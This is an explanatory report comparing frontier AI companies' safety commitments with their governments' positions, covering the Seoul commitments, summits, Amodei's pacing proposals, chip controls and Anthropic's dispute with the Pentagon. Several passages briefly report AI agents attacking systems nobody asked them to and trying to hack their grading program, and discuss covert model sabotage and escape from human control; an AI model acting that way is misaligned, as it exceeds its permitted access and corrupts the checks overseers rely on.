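# When AI companies' safety positions differ from their governments' diplomatic positions

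## What are the safety positions of companies and governments, and how can they be compared?

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish statements about what they will do to keep those systems from causing serious harm. Their governments also take positions on AI, in treaties, summit declarations, votes and speeches, and these do not always match the companies' statements.

On 22 September 2026, US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that a day later the heads of two American AI companies, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation on AI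 safety. At the same meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued against any new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

In this report, a gap is a difference between a company's commitment and its home government's diplomatic position on the same matter. The companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A developer's home government is that of the state where it is based. If a developer has a foreign owner, both states matter. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet.

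A diplomatic position is what a government says, signs, votes for or refuses in its dealings with other states. It can differ from what the same government does at home. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 in which Trump set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. He had already made this arrangement when he rejected international control in September.

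### Where companies and governments state their positions

A developer's most detailed statement is usually its safety framework, a published document in which it sets risk thresholds for its models and explains what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks deal with similar dangers. Participants in discussions around the 2025 Paris summit, summarised in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, said that developers often set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems acting autonomously. They also said that frameworks are difficult to compare because some thresholds describe what a model can do, others describe how much risk it creates, and it is hard to translate one kind into the other.

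Usage policies, by contrast, are the rules a company imposes on its customers. A developer that wants to keep its models out of certain weapons would write the ban there. These policies are a source of conflict because governments are customers too. Tanner and colleagues report that in a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

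Companies also make joint pledges, the best known of which are the Seoul commitments of May 2024. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge with similar wording. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two texts. An industry alliance guided by a Chinese ministry led the domestic effort, so the pledge is hard to treat as the companies' position alone.

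Finally, executives state positions in essays, interviews and speeches. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and called for the leading developers to open themselves fully to independent evaluators. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also a frontier developer, publicly supported the call.

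Governments leave a more formal record of their positions than companies do. They sign or decline to sign declarations, vote on UN resolutions, join treaties and send people to speak for them. The speaker's rank can also be informative. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the United States took part only at working level, and a senior adviser from the White House science office delivered its remarks.

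### What a company undertakes under the Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit. The first 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, and Zhipu.ai from China. The archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, which can be summarized as four steps.

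1. Assess the risks. The company examines what could go wrong with a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider results from outside evaluators and from its home government, again as appropriate.
2. Set thresholds. The company decides at what point a severe risk would be intolerable unless it reduces that risk adequately, and it monitors how close its models are to that point. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples.
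3. Say what happens at the threshold. The company describes its safeguards, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its unreleased weights (the trained parameters that anyone would need to run a copy). It continues developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.
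4. Publish. The company had to put all this into a public safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to report afterwards on how it was carrying the framework out. It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, though it should still share them with trusted parties, its home government included.

Each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories could both keep the pledge while tolerating very different amounts of risk. The pledge provides for no inspector and no penalties, and a company may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, who welcomed the pledge but said that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

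Under one clause, a signatory's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. A government that joins none therefore reduces what its companies have promised, because the clause then adds nothing and each company has only its own judgement and whatever advice it seeks.

Four more companies later signed, bringing the total to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows an update on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) named the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that not all 20 went on to publish a framework.

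### Summits and UN meetings since 2023

The Seoul summit was the second in a series that Britain began. UN meetings and rival gatherings have since grown up around it.

- November 2023, Bletchley Park, England. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The United States, China, Britain and France all signed the Bletchley Declaration.
- 21–22 May 2024, Seoul. Ten countries and the European Union joined the Seoul Declaration. The list in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes the United States, Britain and France but not China. On the second day 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.
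- February 2025, Paris. Sixty nations endorsed a statement calling for an "inclusive" and "open" AI sector. China signed. The United States and Britain did not, as TVC News reported.
- 24 September 2025, New York. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* notes that members disagreed on whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national frameworks.
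- February 2026, New Delhi. India hosted the next summit in the series.
- 15–17 June 2026, Évian, France. The G7 leaders had a working lunch with technology executives, among them people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI. They adopted nine declarations, including one on the safety of children online.
- 25–26 June 2026, Washington. The United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.
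- 6–7 July 2026, Geneva. All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.
- 17–20 July 2026, Shanghai. China hosted its World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

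Governments' positions change, so a comparison should include their dates. The United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations under President Joe Biden, refused to sign the Paris statement a few weeks after Donald Trump took office, and by the summer of 2026 was collecting signatures for its own statement. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but not the Seoul Declaration, and has since begun to build an organisation with a planned headquarters in Shanghai.

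A missing signature is also hard to interpret without the reasons for it. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris declaration, but their objections were nearly opposite. US Vice President J.D. Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security.

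### Why some promises count for more than others

The word "commitment" covers documents of very different strength. The table sets out the main kinds, with the governments' documents below the companies'.

| Document | Who makes it | Who can change it | What a breach leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive's essay or speech | One person, speaking for a company | That person, at any time | Embarrassment |
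| Safety framework | One company | The company | Criticism from people who can compare the text with the company's conduct |
| Joint pledge | Several companies, sometimes with governments as sponsors | Each company, for its own part | Criticism from sponsors and other signatories |
| Leader's speech | A head of state or government | The same leader or the next one | Diplomatic friction |
| Declaration | Several governments | Any of them can stop following it | Diplomatic friction, but normally no legal claim |
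| Treaty | The states that ratify it | The parties, by the treaty's own rules | Legal responsibility towards the other parties |

Signing a treaty is usually only one step toward being bound by it. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. A signatory takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies the convention and the convention enters into force.

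On the company side, Amodei's essay of September 2026 was in one respect the most ambitious of the three kinds of document, since he asked the whole industry to slow down. It was also the easiest to abandon. An essay of this sort is mostly a request to other people, and it gives Anthropic's staff no procedure for responding to a worrying test result. A framework does give them a procedure, and outsiders can check the company's conduct against it, at least where the company publishes enough of its results. But the company can also rewrite its framework.

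Signed pledges are generally more awkward to drop than frameworks, but less precise. The companies made the Seoul commitments in public, alongside their competitors and with two governments as sponsors, so a company that abandons them has more people to answer to. The wording had to be vague for 16 companies to agree to it, and "as appropriate" appears at several of the points that matter most. Counting an essay, a framework and a pledge as three equal commitments would make the companies whose executives write and speak the most look more committed than they are.

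### Comparing one matter at a time

Companies and governments rarely disagree about AI safety as a whole. They disagree about particular things, and five of these come up again and again:

- international rules: whether a company or government wants common standards, and whether it would accept binding ones;
- pace: whether developers should slow the training of more capable models;
- release: when a model may go to the public, and whether its maker should offer it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and its maker cannot withdraw;
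- military use: which uses a developer forbids and which ones its government insists on;
- outside inspection: who may test a model, how early and with how much access.

On each issue, the comparison needs four facts about each side: what it promised, to whom, how firmly, and what it then did. It is easy to overlook who received the promise, but a foreign government deciding whether to act on it (a counterpart) is in a weaker position if the promise went only to the company's customers or home government. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have had agreements since 2024 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal testing body. These agreements provide for inspection by American officials rather than by a counterpart.

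These facts make it possible to call one side more or less demanding than the other on a single issue. Anthropic and the US government are an example of why the label should apply only to that issue. In September 2026, Anthropic was clearly more demanding on international rules, because Amodei wanted common testing standards while Kratsios wanted no new global structure.

The comparison is different for model releases. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure that each release was safe, and Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Yet ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since their first calls to "pace the frontier". Anthropic had earlier tried to release its Mythos model, but the Trump administration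 stalled the release, according to Roytburg.

The executives had promised to slow down if they recognised a threat, and they may have judged the new models safe, so the releases do not prove that they broke their word. But that condition leaves the decision with the company, and outsiders who cannot see the test results have little way of telling whether a company that did not slow down had no reason to or broke its promise. The hold on Mythos is also limited as evidence, because it was a domestic act and gave other countries no assurance about the next model.

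## How far do American developers and Washington differ on international AI rules?

American developers and the Trump administration disagree most about whether an international body should set standards for AI. They mostly agree that the United States should stay ahead of China. Anthropic wants stricter controls on chip exports than Washington has imposed. But the administration was stricter about foreign access to AI models in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest ones.

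### Washington's position from Paris to Shenzhen

When the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025, Vice President Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Seven months later, Kratsios told the UN that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. The same week, specialists discussed "red lines" for AI at AI Safety Connect, an event in New York. The panellists included people from the AI safety institutes of Canada, China and Singapore, but no American official spoke.

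The administration does make international agreements about AI when the subject is trade. In December 2025 it used a non-binding declaration to launch Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined at the initiative's second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The pro-growth statement that the United States and 34 other nations signed that month came out of the same summit. Less than two weeks later, at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, the American speaker focused on adoption and economic growth.

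Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he rejected global AI regulation because the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to ABC News. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that the White House and its allies were isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government rules. Pax Silica's membership does not contradict her, because a government can work with Washington on supply chains without sharing its view of regulation. The European Union, for example, joined in June and has binding AI rules of its own.

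By November Trump sounded less dismissive of the risks. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that at talks in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping asked for AI to stay under human control.

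The November remarks can be reconciled with the September speech. Trump objects to foreign bodies having a say over American companies, and to any rule that would make the United States lose its lead. Neither objection rules out safeguards that Washington chooses for itself and can drop when it likes. But the condition about China means that he alone decides when a guardrail holds the United States back too much, so other governments can't rely much on the remarks.

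### What the companies asked for in June 2026

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their first joint appeal to foreign leaders on 17 June 2026, at the G7 lunch in Évian. They called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The lunch was private, and most public information about it comes from one person who spoke to CNBC and from OpenAI's briefing for reporters.

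According to CNBC's source, Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, and to leave China out. He also wanted them to work together to counter the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. According to OpenAI's briefing, Altman made a broader request for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of AI systems' capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate.

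Both men probably could not have what they wanted, because China has several of the world's leading developers and is unlikely to accept testing standards from a body that excludes it. PYMNTS attributes the idea of excluding China to the technology leaders as a group, but the more specific account attributes it to Amodei, so Altman may not have shared it.

A club of friendly countries under American leadership was probably the easiest of the companies' 2026 requests for Washington to accept. It closely resembles Pax Silica, whose members met in Washington eight days later. But the companies wanted such a club to set standards, while the statement governments signed at that meeting was about growth.

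Anthropic was meanwhile asking for tougher rules at home. A week before the lunch, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions could. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also called for continued leadership and coordination by democratic countries. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a proposed framework for regulating frontier AI. The company wanted audits of frontier models to be binding, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

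In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says that Amodei signed, along with chief scientists and co-founders. Most of the signatories did not run their companies, so the statement is better evidence of industry opinion than of company policy.

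### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), goes further than the June proposals because it is about the speed of development itself. One of his two reasons for changing his mind is that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thinks progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

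His other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

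He defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirming it. He does not propose to halt training. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the evaluation group METR, the kind of access that an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps to its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
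2. Democratic coordination. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is one obstacle, since rivals who agree to slow down together may look like a cartel.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

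Amodei says that a slowdown made little sense when people proposed it as early as 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He argues that current models are far more useful for this research, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make their models safer. His case depends on safety research advancing substantially in that time. If it did not, a slowdown would delay the benefits of AI and leave most of the danger in place.

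ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists several possible agreements that Amodei describes under the third step, from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

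How far Amodei and Washington differ depends on which of these agreements is considered. Two governments could agree directly to ban a narrow set of uses, without creating a new institution. A global standards body is close to what Kratsios told the UN the United States would not accept, and a speed limit on AI development conflicts with Trump's promise not to stifle the technology's growth.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) kept the three steps and added an outline for American legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace the frontier. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The first step is the only one a company can take alone, and the only one put into practice so far.

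### Chips for China

Anthropic is enthusiastic about international cooperation, but one of its demands makes cooperation with China harder. In the September essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), an article on the Chinese government's hostile reply, reports that he also wanted Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

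The demand was not new. Anthropic's statement on the February 2025 Paris summit put the need for democracies to lead in AI first, and connected this to governing the supply of chips. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic before the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China could catch up. He added that Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were based in restricted regions such as China.

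Anthropic argues that the two demands support each other. Its post about possible futures in 2028 describes one scenario in which Washington tightens its controls and another in which it does not. The company thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed in the first, because democracies would then set the norms. A larger lead would also make slowing down less risky for the Americans. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objects that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back. The objection has force, since a government that expects to stay behind under an agreement has less reason to join one.

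The administration has loosened its controls on advanced chips, a decision that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues in its favor that controls also have costs, including lost markets for American companies, and that badly designed ones have often backfired. Whether the decision is wise depends largely on how soon AI might far exceed human abilities. Amodei clearly believes that this is close, in which case a lead of a year or two could be decisive and selling the chips looks reckless. If it is decades away, American companies might gain more by keeping their customers.

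Anthropic wants tighter restrictions on chips than Washington does. A Chinese official who read only the Security Council speeches would be misled about what the company wants.

### At the Security Council

On 23 September Altman told the foreign ministers at the Security Council that the moment called for "extreme care". He asked for international standards, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to tell each other about incidents. Amodei, who spoke by video, said that AI could be a risk to all of humanity if people managed it badly, and that dealing with the risk was a task for the whole industry and the world.

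Both men also said that a few companies should not set the limits alone. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions by themselves, and that accountable governments had to shape those decisions. Their government had just told the same organisation that it would not take part in global regulation.

Among Altman's requests, incident reporting is probably the most likely to be met. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up an incident hotline with China. Those steps suggest that Washington will accept a narrow channel between the two governments even while it rejects anything wider. Around the beginning of October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

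In their remarks to the Council, the two executives mostly made requests of governments. They could promise to report incidents or admit evaluators, but they could not commit the United States to a standard or require a competitor to follow one. A minister they persuaded would still have had to take the matter up with Washington.

### Where Washington is stricter than the companies

A government can reject international rules and still impose strict ones at home. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the voluntary arrangement for up to 30 days' early access to new models. Officials use a classified process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. It also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, where government and industry can coordinate finding and fixing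 software flaws.

Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days apart from identifying which models are covered, and does not directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives only an advisory role to the institute that contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing body. An American official might therefore see a model a month early without anyone having to check whether it was safe.

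Ten days later, the administration used a much stronger power, export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, Mythos and Fable, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI*, a newsletter, that the order took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

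The government then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice, regardless of the executive order's wording.

The order against Anthropic came two days after Axios reported Amodei's call for a government power to block dangerous models. The order resembled what he had called for, but Anthropic had also asked for audits, which would give a company and the public some idea of what a model had to pass. The Commerce Department did not explain the danger, and it acted while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was a safety measure or a way to pressure a difficult supplier.

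The order also restricted access by nationality. If a model is dangerous because it might escape human control, American users pose as much risk as Canadian ones. A ban on foreigners makes more sense if the fear is that a rival state will use or copy the model. PYMNTS reports that the order increased European and Canadian worries about an American "kill switch" over technology they depend on. At the G7 five days later, those governments heard Amodei propose structured access to frontier models, just after Washington had shown that it could end such access in an afternoon.

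The administration's main response to the summer's safety failures was gentler. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. (That day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

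Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. The accord mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

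The accord brings the two sides closer on outside inspection, at least on paper, since Amodei had asked for embedded evaluators 17 days earlier. It does not change their disagreement about international rules, because the companies made these promises only to the president of the United States.

### Where Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta stand

Anthropic and OpenAI have said the most on this subject, but their views shouldn't be taken as the whole industry's. Parekh lists the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters of Amodei's call to slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia sells chips to most of the others, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

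The table compares six developers on four points. The first column draws on PYMNTS, the second on Parekh and the third on Tanner and colleagues. The entries on the accord follow Basu and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which lists the same signatories.

| Company | Call for a US-led coalition, June 2026 | Call to slow down, September 2026 | Testing agreement with the US government | White House accord |
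|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made it | Made it | 2024 | Signed |
| OpenAI | Made it | Supported it | 2024 | Signed |
| Google | Made it, through Google DeepMind | Supported it, through Google DeepMind | May 2026, for Google DeepMind | Signed |
| Microsoft | Not named | Supported it | May 2026 | Not a signatory |
| xAI | Not named | Supported it | May 2026 | Signed |
| Meta | Attended the lunch | Not named | Not named | Signed |

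Google DeepMind is the closest to Anthropic and OpenAI, since its head, Demis Hassabis, addressed the G7 lunch and supported the slowdown. Microsoft and xAI are harder to place. Their leaders publicly agreed that development should slow, but that does not necessarily mean they want an international body to ensure it, and Elon Musk's support for the essay does not show what he thinks of its third step. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on a UN-backed commission on AI with heads of state and executives from several rival companies, but the commission's priority is bringing people online, not frontier safety.

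Meta has said the least. Its representative at Évian, Alex Wang, was one of about a dozen executives who attended besides those making the proposal. The company's clearest recent commitment is the accord, which suits the administration's preference for self-regulation. On this evidence, Meta does not visibly differ from Washington on international rules.

### Why the companies ask for rules

People who doubt the companies' motives usually suspect them of seeking public goodwill before selling shares, or rules that would protect their position. The companies say they are afraid of what they are building, and the same company could have all three motives.

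There is decent evidence that the developers' fear is real. Amodei's account of the swarm is specific, and he concedes that his own company had similar incidents. Embedded evaluators are also a business risk, because they have employee-like access and can report embarrassing things they find. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. He also delayed OpenAI's initial public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

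The evidence about OpenAI is mixed, however. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives may have become more worried since then, but the report makes it harder to accept OpenAI's caution as sincere without further evidence.

Several experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Both companies had a financial reason to care about their reputations that month. A leaked version of Anthropic's prospectus, the document for investors in its share sale, described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least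 $30 billion from private investors, so delaying its share sale was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds.

Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong. But it counts a little against the theory that the warnings were salesmanship, since few investors want to hear that the product might end civilisation. Quarrelling in public with a president who can withdraw the company's models also seems unlikely to please investors. Anthropic completed its share sale in November and now has less need of their goodwill, so its later conduct will be a better test.

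Anthropic's lead raises the suspicion that the rules it supports would protect its own position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company is winning the race he wants to slow, and asks why the industry should police itself. Slowing every developer tends to preserve their current ranking. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The chip controls he wants would hurt Chinese developers, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

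However, most of the rules that Amodei proposes would apply to frontier developers, including Anthropic, and not to smaller companies that train weaker models. Rules that protect incumbents usually burden newcomers. The suspicion is therefore strongest for the chip controls and for agreements among the leading companies on speed, and weakest for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted before anyone else had to.

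Critics most often point out that both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within days of calling for a slowdown. This fits all three explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. A company that feared AI's risks might still release a model if it thought that holding back alone would hand the market to a less careful rival, and Amodei's plan makes coordination a separate step for roughly that reason. But Altman gave up this defence when he told the Security Council that OpenAI did not believe it was locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down. If that is right, OpenAI chose to release its new model that month when it could have waited.

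## Can a company keep limits on military use that its own government rejects?

Anthropic tried to keep two limits on what the US military could do with its AI models, and in 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful. Neither ruled that the Pentagon must buy an AI model on the seller's terms, so in practice an American company can keep such limits only if it accepts losing the military as a customer.

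### What Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users already had looser terms than the public and could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But their terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks a target without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin's ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), gives the fullest public account of the dispute.

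In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

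On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to the military by declaring the company a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from defence work. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to make Anthropic supply it without the restrictions.

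Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal supply chain risk designation on 3 March. It was the first the government had applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

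The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mostly over who had the authority to rule out a use.

### The Pentagon's case

Voters can remove a president who misuses AI in war, but not the head of Anthropic. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar point after an early court victory, saying that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

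Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. He objects to a company supplying something that missions depend on while keeping control over its lawful uses. For example, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said to him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If he understood them correctly, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during a battle.

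The Pentagon also argued that a supplier able to influence its own model is a security risk, whatever its contract says. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles the company chose, and Claude refuses some tasks as a result. A supplier that disapproved of a war could train the next version to perform badly in certain operations, and testers might not notice because nobody can fully predict what a large model will do. Government lawyers told the California court that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Two of the three appeals judges seemed to share the worry at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Neomi Rao, calling the technology "a fundamental black box".

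### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon could have bought another company's model, as a customer who dislikes a seller's terms normally can. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But Hegseth also tried to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic on matters unrelated to defence.

The technical evidence in the California case mostly favours Anthropic too. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the military, the model does not change, and the company cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before approving it. The two limits were only written terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

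Hidden training remains possible, but that is true of every supplier. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted. That is a weak basis for singling out a company that had stated its objections openly, since a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the clause and keep quiet.

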